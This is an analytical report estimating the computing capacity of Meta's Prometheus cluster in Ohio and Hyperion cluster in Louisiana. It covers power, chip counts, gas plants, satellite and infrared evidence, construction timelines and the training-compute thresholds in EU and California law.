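# Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion clusters and the training runs they could support

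## Background: Meta's superintelligence lab, its two clusters and how compute is measured

Prometheus and Hyperion are two very large computing sites that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is building to develop artificial intelligence. Prometheus, in and around New Albany, Ohio, has been partly running since late 2025. Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is still under construction, and Meta plans to expand it to 5 gigawatts of power. The company announced both as the computing base for Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that builds its Muse models.

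A cluster's size limits how large a training run its owner can carry out. A training run is the computation that produces one AI model from beginning to end. A company with more chips working together can finish a larger run in the same number of weeks, and larger runs have generally produced more capable models. For Meta, it is much harder to determine whether any run comes near the limit than to estimate the limit itself.

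### From Llama 4 to Meta Superintelligence Labs

Until 2025 Meta's main contribution to the field was Llama, a family of language models that anyone could download, run and modify. The fourth generation, Llama 4, came out in April 2025. Quartz wrote that summer that it had failed to impress developers, and Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that critics widely panned it as a dud. Meta later admitted that it had raised some of its published test scores by using specialised versions of the model that it had not released.

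Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by rebuilding the company's AI organisation around new people. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent nonvoting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for other companies' models. Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta as its first chief AI officer. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, treats the deal as the price of hiring Wang and the best of Scale's safety and evaluation staff.

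Meta announced the new division to staff on 30 June, in a memo that Fortune obtained. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) reported that MSL combined Meta's existing model-building, product and research teams with a new lab for the next generation of models. Nat Friedman, former head of the software platform GitHub, joined to run AI products and applied research, and the memo named 11 researchers whom Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. "Superintelligence" has no agreed definition, but it usually means a system far beyond human ability in nearly every field.

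Two weeks later, on 14 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote about the clusters on Threads, Meta's social network. "We’re calling the first one Prometheus and it’s coming online in ’26," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers* (2025). Hyperion was to grow to 5 gigawatts over several years, according to The Independent's *Mark Zuckerberg racing to create first multi-gigawatt AI data centre*. In the trade press, Capacity's *Zuckerberg* (2025) described Prometheus as a 1-gigawatt site, and PPC Land reported an intermediate target for Hyperion of 2 gigawatts by 2030.

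Zuckerberg put the cost at "hundreds of billions of dollars" and said the clusters would give MSL "by far the greatest compute per researcher", according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta to invest ‘hundreds of billions’ in new multi-gigawatt AI data centers* (2025). Compute is the field's word for computing power as a resource that a company can buy, ration and run short of. Meta was hiring researchers away from its rivals at the time, so the promise was probably also a recruiting pitch.

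### Watts, chips and H100-equivalents

An AI cluster is many specialised chips, most often graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia, connected by fast links so that they can share one computation. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Building Massive Gigawatt Data Centers* noted that when Zuckerberg made the announcement, most working AI clusters had hundreds of megawatts of electrical capacity. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly what a city the size of San Diego needs.

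The size of a computing cluster is often given in watts because companies have to arrange power years ahead, with utilities and permit offices, which makes it the figure outsiders can most easily find out. But power alone is not enough to work out how much calculating a site can do. A count of chips is a closer measure, but chips differ a great deal in speed from one generation to the next, and a large site may hold several kinds. Analysts therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used older chip, that would have the same peak speed as all the chips combined.

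A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP *per second*, while a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

A chip's speed also depends on numerical precision, because it works faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. H100e figures here refer to 8-bit numbers, the format that most frontier training runs use, as far as the research group Epoch AI knows. At that precision, an H100 has a peak of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Nvidia's data sheet gives double that figure because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that training runs do not generally use.

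One site is enough to show how the units fit together. Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers, and its guide to the database uses OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at a stage when two of the buildings were operating. Epoch AI put the power available to the computers at 206 megawatts and their peak speed at 5.04 × 10^20 operations per second. The conversion is a single division:

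5.04 × 10^20 ÷ 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 254,700 H100e

The buildings need far fewer than 255,000 actual chips, because newer chips are faster than the H100. A B200, a later Nvidia model, has a peak of about 5 × 10^15 operations per second in Nvidia's GB200 servers. About 100,000 of them would supply the speed in the example, each accounting for roughly 2 kilowatts. So 206 megawatts, 100,000 chips and 255,000 H100e can all describe the same two buildings.

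An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies that by 1.82 to cover the processors, switches and storage around it, which makes about 1.27 kilowatts per chip. If those buildings held H100s instead, the same 206 megawatts would run about 162,000 of them and provide more than a third less computing power. Anyone who converts megawatts into compute without knowing the type of chip can be wrong by that much, even without other errors.

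For a sense of scale, the leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100e, by the estimate of Epoch AI.

### Which watts, and when

The 206 megawatts at Abilene are IT power, meaning the electricity available to the servers, network and storage. The whole site needed 288 megawatts because it also powers cooling and lighting and loses some electricity on the way to the machines. In Epoch AI's breakdown, servers draw 1.53 watts in total for every watt their GPUs draw. Switches and other equipment between the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and losses multiply it again by 1.4. The site therefore needs 2.44 watts for every watt the GPUs draw, so the GPUs account for about two-fifths of its power capacity.

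Epoch AI's default for the last step is 1.2 for large technology companies, which tend to run more efficient sites. Headlines rarely make clear whether a figure refers to total site power or IT power. If Hyperion's 5 gigawatts is total site power, the computers would get about 4.2 gigawatts at a ratio of 1.2 and about 3.6 at 1.4. If it is IT power, the site will need 6 gigawatts or more.

Both figures are capacities, meaning the most power a site can draw at one moment. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI, because machines sit idle or go down for maintenance. A utility's record of electricity delivered will therefore look low compared with the site's capacity, even when both are correct.

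The difference between planned and operating capacity causes the most confusion. Data centers of this size open building by building over months or years. Abilene had 206 megawatts of IT power at the stage used in the example, and Epoch AI's current figure is 824 megawatts. Hyperion's 5 gigawatts are still only planned, and a training run can use only chips that are installed and switched on.

Meta does not publish a running count of those chips, so most figures for its sites are outside estimates. Epoch AI's researchers buy satellite images, count the cooling units on and around each building, work out how much heat those units can remove, and infer how much power the computers inside can use. They assume a chip type based on the owner's recent purchases, and compare the result with permits and company statements where they can find them.

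The method can go wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which they rejected as unrealistic for its size. They estimate that their figures for IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. If they estimate 1 gigawatt, the true value is therefore probably between about 0.7 and 1.4 gigawatts.

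### Three uses of the same chips

Training a model has two main phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. A program shows the model a passage, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual continuation, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of fragments of text. Researchers call the remaining error the loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a measure of how well the raw model can compress the information in text.

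Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts whole tasks, such as fixing a software bug, and the training program adjusts it according to how well it does. Kan and colleagues explain that each task needs an environment for the model to work in, tools to use there, and a way to check the answer. The check may be a set of automatic tests or, for work with no single right answer, a list of criteria that a person or another model applies.

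Much of the computing in RL goes into having the model write out long solutions, many of which fail. This resembles the third use of the chips, serving, which means running a finished model to answer users. Serving doesn't change the model, but it continues for as long as people use the product, and for a company with Meta's audience it can take up a great many chips.

The same GPUs can do all three jobs, and an operator can move them from one to another, but a chip that is answering questions in WhatsApp is not available for training. Meta also uses AI chips to run the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its apps. A site's capacity is therefore an upper limit on the compute used for training, and the actual amount may be well below it.

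The runs of most interest are frontier runs, which are meant to produce a model as good as the best in the world at the time. No fixed number of FLOP defines a frontier run, because a run that would have led the field in 2024 may be ordinary now, and a company with better methods may reach the frontier with less compute than a rival.

### Why outsiders estimate training compute

Companies seldom publish how much compute went into a model. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public cannot see what happens inside AI labs, and proposes, among other things, that labs report how they divide up their compute. Until they do, outsiders have to estimate it. These estimates matter legally because lawmakers in Europe and California have made training compute the test for which models fall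 under their strictest transparency and safety rules.

In the European Union, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. This year's amendments to the AI Act kept that threshold, which appears in the text as of 27 July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold, as experts and several governments want. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months and found no commitment from the Commission to change it.

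California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one whose training exceeded that amount, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or RL (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including Meta, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendation on whether the definition still fits. New York and Illinois have taken up similar frameworks, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

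Both thresholds look low next to today's clusters. At peak speed, the two Abilene buildings would perform 10^25 operations in five and a half hours and 10^26 in a little over two days. Real training runs would take longer, because no training program keeps every chip at its peak, but only by a matter of days.

A leading model need not be far above the line. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites Anthropic's disclosure this month that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including RL. Some of those models advanced the frontier. A company with a gigawatt of chips may therefore not be training models that need all of them.

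### From megawatts to models

An estimate of the training runs that Prometheus and Hyperion could support starts with how much IT power Prometheus has today and which chips use it, then how much Hyperion will add and by what date. The chips sit in many buildings, some of them far apart, and count towards a single run only if the links between them are fast enough, so the network needs to be checked before the chips are added together.

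The largest training run each cluster could support, in FLOP, is then the combined speed of its chips multiplied by the length of the run, reduced to account for interruptions and for chips running below their peak speed. The compute Meta uses for its apps, advertising, users' questions and smaller experiments must be subtracted from that maximum. The result depends on a series of estimates, and the best way to test it is to compare it with the compute Meta used to train its existing models, from Llama 4 to the Muse series.

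## Establishing how much of Prometheus is running

A little under half of Prometheus was running on 31 August 2026, if the finished site is as large as Epoch AI expects. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Meta Prometheus* (2026), lists 471 megawatts of power available to the computers on that day and chips equivalent to about 536,000 H100s. Eight more tents were due to start running by the end of November, and some very likely have.

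Meta has given a less precise figure. In *Inside Prometheus*, four of its engineers (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) wrote on 19 October that the first phase was complete and that the cluster had "hundreds of thousands of GPUs". Epoch AI assumes that the chips are Nvidia B300s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100e, which puts its estimate at about 214,000 chips. That is consistent with Meta's phrase, but so is 600,000, so a narrower range has to come from what is visible from outside.

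### Tents, leased buildings and conventional halls

Lee and colleagues report that Meta broke ground in New Albany in 2017 and that the site handled ordinary web traffic until about two years ago. Meta has expanded Prometheus around that older campus, using whatever facilities it could get fastest. Epoch AI counts 27 buildings, spread along the full length of the town's business park, and calls the arrangement a patchwork.

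The first six buildings include conventional Meta halls and one owned by QTS, which builds and leases out data centers. Together they have 368 megawatts of IT power. Vantage, which also leases out data centers, is building three more, at about 64 megawatts each. The other 18 buildings are tents. Dividing the capacity added at each step in Epoch AI's timeline by the number of tents added gives about 26 megawatts and 29,000 H100e per tent. At that rate, the tents will supply about 45 percent of the site's computing power once all 18 are running.

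Meta calls its tents "rapid deployment structures". *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, a survey by the newsletter Measured AI, describes a long rectangular building with an aluminium frame and a pitched roof, covered in waterproof, puncture-proof fabric. Meta can put one up in months, while a conventional data center takes about four years.

Contractors began clearing land for the first two halls in April 2022, and Epoch AI counts the first of them as running from October 2025, three and a half years later. In March 2026, satellite images showed work starting on a new group of tents at the northern end of the park. Nearly all of these tents had roofs by mid-May, and by the end of August they looked finished.

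The speed comes partly from leaving out full backup power. A conventional data center has enough diesel generators to keep its computers running if the grid fails. The southern tents get their electricity from a gas plant with no grid connection, and Measured AI found that the plant had eight 500-kilowatt diesel generators. These 4 megawatts were there to restart the plant from cold and could not have kept even one tent running. Batteries replaced some of the generators in late 2025.

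Spare gas generators and a larger bank of batteries protect the tents against a power failure. Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*, a profile of the gas plants, reports 45 battery containers beside each plant. If they are the Tesla model that Meta uses at another Ohio site, they can deliver about 86 megawatts per plant, less than half of what the plant supplies.

This tradeoff is reasonable for training, because a training program saves its progress at intervals and can resume after a power cut, repeating only the work done since the last save. A power cut would immediately interrupt a product that answers users, so the tents are probably better suited to training than to serving. Their fabric skin also protects the machines less than concrete would, although Measured AI describes the structures as hurricane-rated.

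### Why the tents wait for gas

Two gas plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, supply the first 12 tents. Williams, an Oklahoma gas pipeline company, built them about 4.5 miles apart and runs them for Meta under a ten-year agreement. Each can supply up to 200 megawatts. Neither connects to the public grid, so all their power goes to Meta. Other buildings on the campus use the grid, and Cleanview expects Meta to connect the tents to it too once the agreement ends.

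Meta chose on-site gas for speed. *Socrates South Shows the Benefits of Consumer-Regulated Electricity* (Fisher and Abi-Nader, 2026) dates the first state filings for Socrates South to March 2025 and its start to August 2026. Permits took about three of those 17 months and construction took 14. Waiting for a conventional grid supply can take a data center six to ten years. Fisher and Abi-Nader campaign for off-grid power and argue for it in the article, but they took the dates from the filings.

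Even 17 months is much longer than a tent takes to build, so Meta can finish a shell before it has the power to run it, as has already happened. Epoch AI judged the last six tents to be complete in August 2026, but it does not expect them to run until a third plant, Socrates the Younger, opens in 2028. Argus Media's *Williams to supply gas, power to meet Ohio demand* (2026) puts the start of service in the second half of that year. Unless Meta finds other power for them, those tents will stand idle for around two years.

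Measured AI gives three figures for the capacity of the Socrates South gas plant, all correct but measuring different things. The plant's 15 turbines and 15 piston engines have a combined nameplate capacity, the output printed on the machines, of about 307 megawatts. On a 95°F (35°C) day they can deliver 258 megawatts, because turbines lose power in hot air. The permit caps the plant's net output at 200 megawatts, which leaves room for units to fail or go down for repair.

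A similar difference probably explains why reports conflict on the capacity of Socrates the Younger. Argus Media put it at 340 megawatts in February. When the state approved the plant in June, Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant* (2026) reported 250 megawatts with battery storage.

### How outsiders tell that a building is running

Most of the evidence comes from satellite photographs taken weeks or months apart. For a conventional hall, Epoch AI looks for a finished roof, then cooling and power equipment along the walls, then paved ground and no construction machinery. In October 2025 it counted Building 1 as running because little construction work remained around it, but did not yet count Building 2, where some work was continuing. By January 2026 Buildings 2 to 6 showed all of these signs.

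When there is no photograph from the right month, Epoch AI estimates a building's start date from the typical interval between getting its roof and starting operation. It dated Building 4 to 20 September 2025 this way. Such a date could easily be wrong by weeks, but the error no longer affects the total.

These signs show that a building is ready for use, but not that its computers are on. The difference matters for the tents because they look complete so early. In May 2026 the southern tents appeared structurally finished, but Epoch AI left them out of its count because construction was continuing there and at the gas plant next door.

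Observers therefore turned to the power plant, where each gas turbine has an exhaust stack visible from above. Epoch AI counted seven stacks at Socrates South in January and ten in March. Cleanview saw 15 turbines in images from early April but judged only nine complete. By mid-May it counted 11 complete turbines and seven of the 15 piston engines in place. The two groups differ slightly on what a finished turbine looks like, which gives a fair sense of the method's precision. Such counts can date a plant's start to within a month or two, but they can't show how much power it is producing.

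Infrared video can help show how much of Prometheus is running. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which has to leave the building, so the roof vents of a working tent look brighter in infrared than those of an idle one. Turbine exhaust is hot as well, so one drone flight can record which tents are warm and which generators are running.

### The reading of 31 August 2026

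A drone operated by RAAD, a supplier of aerial footage, filmed the southern tents and Socrates South on 31 August. The vents were bright on Buildings 7 to 10 and dark on Buildings 11 and 12, so four of the six tents (67 percent) were giving off heat. At Socrates South, turbines with a combined nameplate capacity of 138.8 megawatts were running, or 69 percent of the plant's 200 megawatts. Epoch AI took the similar percentages as confirmation that four tents were in operation.

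The match is less exact than it looks because 138.8 megawatts is the nameplate capacity of the running turbines, while 200 megawatts is the most the permit allows the whole plant to send out. The running turbines made up 45 percent of the plant's full nameplate capacity, and they may not have been running at full power.

Four full tents would have used nearly all the power the running turbines could supply. Epoch AI puts the tents' combined IT power at 103 megawatts. With cooling and losses, at the overhead ratios of 1.2 to 1.4 that apply to sites like this, they would need 124 to 144 megawatts. The turbines' 138.8 megawatts falls within that range, though on a very hot day the turbines could produce only about 116.

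There is therefore good evidence that four tents were working, but weaker evidence that all four were full, because a vent is warm even when only half the racks behind it are running. But the four tents account for only 117,000 of the 536,000 H100e, so the total would fall by about 11 percent if they were half full.

Fisher and Abi-Nader had written the day before that Socrates South was delivering 200 megawatts. That was probably the plant's capacity rather than its output, because an off-grid plant can produce only as much as its customer uses, and two of the six tents were cold.

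The August figure could also be too low. Epoch AI counted none of the northern tents because footage from 19 August showed no turbines running at Socrates North, only three small diesel generators. But Meta has another source of power nearby, a substation that AEP Ohio, the local utility, had built for a planned Intel chip factory. When Intel postponed the factory, AEP agreed to let Meta use the substation until the end of 2028. According to Measured AI, Meta has been able to draw up to 250 megawatts from it since April 2026, over temporary lines.

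It isn't clear which buildings that power reaches. It may feed halls that Epoch AI already counts. If all of it went to the northern tents, it could run about 190 megawatts of computers, or some 220,000 H100e, that no one has counted. Infrared footage of the northern vents would settle where it goes.

The estimate of computing capacity depends less on the type of chip than on the power. Epoch AI assumes B300s throughout, whereas Lee and colleagues describe two Nvidia platforms at the site, with a third on the way. One is the older GB200, and Measured AI identifies the other as the GB300, which contains B300 chips. At 8-bit precision, a GB200 system provides slightly more H100e per megawatt than a GB300, because the newer chip draws more power and its gains are mostly at lower precision. If the whole site used GB200s, 471 megawatts would support about 580,000 H100e, only 8 percent more than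 Epoch AI's figure.

The power estimate could be off by much more. The usual margin for this kind of estimate is a factor of 1.4 either way, which would put the true figure for August between about 340 and 660 megawatts. Most of the uncertainty is in the figure for the six halls. The figure for the tents should be more reliable, because the permit limits how much power Socrates South can send them.

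### The timeline, and whether the November step happened

Epoch AI last updated its timeline on 2 October 2026. Everything after August is a projection.

| Date | What Epoch AI counts as running | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The first halls | 87,000 | 76 MW |
| January 2026 | Buildings 1 to 6 | 419,000 | 368 MW |
| August 2026 | Four southern tents added | 536,000 | 471 MW |
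| 30 November 2026 (projected) | Two southern and six northern tents added | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| July 2027 (projected) | Three Vantage buildings added | 989,000 | 868 MW |
| Third quarter of 2028 (projected) | Last six tents added | 1,164,000 | 1,022 MW |

The site grew in two bursts, with a pause of more than seven months between January and August, when the tents did not yet have gas. The largest remaining step was due on 30 November, when the full output of both Socrates plants was to bring eight tents online at once and raise the site's computing power by 44 percent.

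The generators appear to have come online early. On 3 August, Williams (2026) announced with its quarterly results that it had completed the first phase of Socrates and expected to complete the second in the fourth quarter. On 2 November, four weeks before the date in Epoch AI's timeline, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Williams Companies Beats Q3 2026 Revenue by 10%, Eyes Upper EBITDA Range* (2026) reported that Williams's chief executive, Chad Zamarin, had described the project as fully online ahead of schedule.

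However, Zamarin was speaking about power plants, and Williams doesn't run the computers. Socrates South gives some idea of the delay between finishing a plant and running the computers it powers. Williams had finished the plant by 3 August, and four weeks later two of its six tents were still cold.

If the northern tents followed at the same pace, four of the six would have been running by the end of November. The two remaining southern tents have had three months to catch up. Together, these tents would bring Prometheus to about 625 megawatts and 710,000 H100e. This estimate extrapolates from one plant, and no one has published infrared footage to confirm it. For early December 2026, direct evidence supports 536,000 H100e, and the projection is 770,000. The true figure is more likely to be in the upper half of that range.

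Zuckerberg promised a gigawatt in 2026. With the November step complete, Epoch AI's estimate of 676 megawatts of IT power would correspond to 810 to 950 megawatts for the whole site, including cooling. Prometheus would end the year somewhat short of the promise, though the margin of error is wide enough that Meta could have met it.

The same conversion removes most of the disagreement between two figures from the spring. Measured AI reported more than 500 megawatts of AI computing already installed, while Epoch AI had 368 megawatts. Epoch AI's figure becomes 440 to 515 megawatts when counted as total site power.

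The last row of the table is the least certain. Epoch AI calls its date for the final six tents conservative, but that date, 1 July 2028, is the first day of the half-year in which Williams plans to start the Socrates the Younger plant. If the tents depend on that plant, they are more likely to start late than early. They could run sooner if Meta brings in power from elsewhere.

### One gigawatt, three gigawatts or a million GPUs

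Published figures for Prometheus's finished size differ by a factor of about three. Epoch AI projects 1,022 megawatts of IT power. In July 2026, Kan and colleagues wrote that the cluster had expanded from about 1 gigawatt to more than 3 gigawatts. Meta gives no power figure for the larger plan, but Lee and colleagues expect "roughly 1 million distributed GPUs" at full scale.

To compare them, the million GPUs need converting into power. Epoch AI's projection provides the ratio:

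1,164,000 H100e ÷ 2.5 H100e per chip ≈ 466,000 chips

1,022 MW ÷ 466,000 chips ≈ 2.2 kW of IT power per chip

1,000,000 chips × 2.2 kW ≈ 2.2 GW

A million B300s would therefore need more than twice the power that Epoch AI expects the site to have. Adding cooling and losses brings the total to between 2.6 and 3.1 gigawatts. If Kan and colleagues mean total site power, their figure and Meta's describe clusters of about the same size, and Epoch AI's is the outlier.

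The most likely reason is that Epoch AI counts fewer sites. Its 27 buildings are in the New Albany business park. Kan and colleagues also count 27 data centers, but across six campuses, one of which is 75 to 80 kilometres from the rest, so the two lists are very unlikely to be the same. Measured AI says Prometheus also includes space that Meta rents from other operators in the region. Some of that capacity may already be running. If so, Epoch AI's current figure is too low for the whole cluster, even if it is right for New Albany.

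However, much of the 3 gigawatts must still be only planned. Kan and colleagues themselves wrote that Meta had somewhat less than a gigawatt under construction at Prometheus in July.

Meta's plans for power and land also point to growth beyond Epoch AI's list. Cathy Cowan Becker, an opponent of the gas plants, described a fourth one, NEO, in *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board* (2026), a call for public comments ahead of a hearing on 6 October. According to Becker, NEO would supply Prometheus with 500 megawatts and be the largest of the four. None of the tents in Epoch AI's timeline needs NEO. Meta also owns 801 acres of undeveloped land in central Ohio, more than the 740 acres of its main New Albany campus.

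Those supplies still couldn't power a million GPUs. The four gas plants would provide 1,150 megawatts at their permitted or proposed output. The halls and the Vantage buildings would draw another 670 to 780 megawatts if they all run on grid power. That makes 1.8 to 1.9 gigawatts, about a gigawatt short. Meta's nuclear contracts can't be counted toward the gap, because most of that electricity goes into a regional grid that serves many other customers, and the contracts don't show how much of it Prometheus will use. The missing gigawatt would have to come from the outlying campuses or from grid connections that Meta hasn't disclosed.

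Another possible explanation is that Meta counts GPUs differently. Each chip in the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, consists of two pieces of silicon in one package. If Meta counted each piece as a GPU, a million GPUs would mean 500,000 packages and 1.1 gigawatts, very close to Epoch AI's projection. If Meta meant a million H100e, the figure would fit even better, since Epoch AI projects 1,164,000.

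Either reading would resolve the dispute, but the wording of Meta's article counts against both. Lee and colleagues count 72 GPUs in each rack system, which is the number of whole packages, and they give the million as a number of GPUs, without converting it to an equivalent number of older chips.

The mix of chips explains even less. GB200s need about 2 kilowatts each, so a million of them would still take 2 gigawatts. A larger share of newer chips would probably raise the requirement, because power per chip has risen with each recent generation, from about 1.3 kilowatts for an H100 to 2.2 for a B300. Meta's next platform uses Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation.

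The dispute matters less for training runs in 2027 than its size suggests. NEO was still in its public hearing in October 2026. If it were built at the pace of Socrates South, construction would take 14 months after approval, so its first power would come in 2028. Until then, growth in New Albany has to come from the tents and leased buildings that Epoch AI already lists. They would bring the site to about 870 megawatts of IT power by the middle of 2027, plus whatever the outlying campuses add.

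## Establishing what Hyperion will provide and when

Hyperion has no computers running yet, so Meta cannot use it for training today. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, a database entry last updated on 21 September 2026, projects that the first phase will open at the start of 2028 with 1,632 megawatts of IT power and computing power equivalent to about 4.1 million H100s. That is more than five times the 770,000 H100 equivalents projected for Prometheus at the end of November, and nearly three times the computing power of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI lists as the largest AI data center now running. The widely reported 5 gigawatts depend on a later expansion, and Louisiana's regulators have not yet approved the power plants for it.

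### How the plan grew

Meta announced the site in December 2024 as a $10 billion data center of more than 4 million square feet, on 2,250 acres at Holly Ridge in rural northeast Louisiana. Seven months later, Zuckerberg gave its planned capacity as 5 gigawatts, and Meta set a nearer target of 2 gigawatts by 2030.

In *Meta's Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size*, Goldman (2026) reported in February that Meta had quietly bought about 1,400 adjoining acres a few months earlier, bringing the total to about 3,650. Goldman visited the new land and saw heavy equipment, utility markings and workers, all signs of early site preparation.

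Meta made the expansion official on 13 July 2026. The state's announcement, Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, describes a campus of nearly 10 million square feet with 5 gigawatts of IT capacity. Because IT capacity counts only the computers, the whole site would need 6 to 7 gigawatts once cooling and losses are included. By then the budget had grown fivefold (Stan, 2026, *Meta's Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town*).

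Some of these figures are much firmer than others, so the table lists them from firmest to least firm. Entergy Louisiana is the utility that will supply the site.

| Figure | What stands behind it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Six buildings, 1.5 GW | Construction | Under way, none operating |
| Three gas plants, 2,262 MW | Regulators' approval, August 2025 | Two under construction since December 2025 |
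| 1.8 GW grid connection | Grid operator's plan | Due 1 December 2026 |
| Seven more gas plants, about 5,200 MW | Agreement between Meta and Entergy | Regulators due to vote on 16 December |
| Nearly 10 million square feet, 5 GW of IT power | Meta's public commitment | No completion date |

### What stands at Holly Ridge

Contractors began clearing the land in December 2024 and were laying foundations by October 2025. In satellite images from April 2026, Buildings 1 and 2 had finished roofs and most of their cooling equipment, while work on the roofs and cooling of Buildings 3 and 6 continued. In July, Kan and colleagues counted 1.5 gigawatts under construction across six buildings. Three were standard 100-megawatt halls, and the others were 400 megawatts each, which would make them the largest single data center buildings in the world.

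That count is close to Epoch AI's projection, though the two may not cover the same buildings. Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch AI's dataset, lists nine buildings for the first phase. If the 1.5 gigawatts is IT power, the other three buildings add only about 130 megawatts. If it is total site power, the six buildings have 1.1 to 1.25 gigawatts of IT power, and the other three must supply the rest.

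Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image is still from April. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) includes an aerial photograph of the campus taken on 8 October, but no count of finished buildings. The size of the workforce suggests construction was still accelerating over the summer. In *One Year In*, a progress report from December 2025, Meta expected a peak of 5,000 construction workers by June 2026. The July announcement raised the expected peak to 7,500.

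Epoch AI takes its opening date for Hyperion, 1 January 2028, from a Meta blog post about the first phase. That date implies three years from clearing the land to opening, slightly less than the three and a half years that the first conventional hall at Prometheus took. In November 2025, Epoch AI compared the largest American sites and found that they took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt after construction began.

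Some buildings could open sooner. In March 2026, the cooling towers on one building at a Google site in Fort Wayne, Indiana, were a little less than half done, and Epoch AI expected that building to be running by December. Hyperion's first two buildings looked further along in April than the Fort Wayne building had in March, so they could be physically ready in the first half of 2027.

January 2028 looks early for the phase as a whole. Epoch AI's sources include a credit rating report that describes a 2.064-gigawatt campus, which would have 1,632 megawatts of IT power at an overhead ratio of about 1.26. The projection therefore implies that roughly the whole original campus will be running by then. But The Lens, a New Orleans news site, reported in August 2025 that the original data center was due for completion in 2030, the same year as Zuckerberg's 2-gigawatt target. Hyperion will probably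 open building by building between 2027 and 2030.

Charts of the monthly data can give a false impression of when Hyperion's capacity will arrive. Globaia's figures rise in a straight line between the last two dates in Epoch AI's timeline, December 2026 and January 2028. Its figure of nearly 2 million H100e for Hyperion in June 2027 is therefore interpolated rather than based on any observation of the site.

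### Power for the first phase

The tents at Prometheus get their power from private gas plants with no grid connection. Hyperion will draw power from the public grid, so it needs substations and power lines as well as enough power plants.

MISO, which operates the grid across much of the central United States, had planned new substations at Holly Ridge to serve a load of 1.8 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected them to enter service on 1 December 2026. If the campus can draw only 1.8 gigawatts, it could run about 1.5 gigawatts of computers at an overhead ratio of 1.2, or 92 percent of Epoch AI's projection.

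The power plants take longer to build. Entergy's first three for Meta have a capacity of 754 megawatts each. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) reports that the Louisiana Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, approved them and a 500-kilovolt transmission line by four votes to one on 20 August 2025. They are combined-cycle plants, which burn gas in one turbine and use the waste heat to make steam for another. They get more electricity from the same gas than a simple turbine, but take longer to build than the small turbines and engines in Ohio.

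Louisiana Economic Development announced the start of work on two of Entergy's power plants in *Entergy Louisiana breaks ground on new state of the art generation facilities*. Construction of the two plants, together called the Franklin Farms Power Station, began in December 2025, and their combined capacity will be about 1,500 megawatts. Hawkins reported last month that one of the plants Entergy is building for Meta is over its original budget.

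Epoch AI assumes that all three plants will be finished by January 2028 and will act as backup, with the grid carrying the main load. Data Center Dynamics' *Environmental groups move to block power supply*, published before the approval, warned that any delay to the plants could delay Meta too. The buildings that open in 2027 can probably start without the new plants, because Entergy may be able to run them from its existing plants once the substations work. The complete first phase probably does need the new plants, because Entergy justified them by the size of Meta's demand and would have had little reason to build them if it already had 1.8 gigawatts to spare.

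### Where 4.1 million H100e comes from

Epoch AI projects that Hyperion's first phase would have about 2.4 times as much electrical power as Prometheus had at the end of November, but 5.4 times as much computing power. The computing gap is larger because Epoch AI assumes that Prometheus uses Nvidia's B300 chips and that Hyperion will use Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation.

Meta has not said which chips it will install, so Epoch AI infers the type from Meta's likely purchases, assuming chips go into service about three months after they are sold. Rubin is a reasonable guess for a Meta building that opens in 2028, since Meta's engineers have named Vera Rubin as the next platform for Prometheus.

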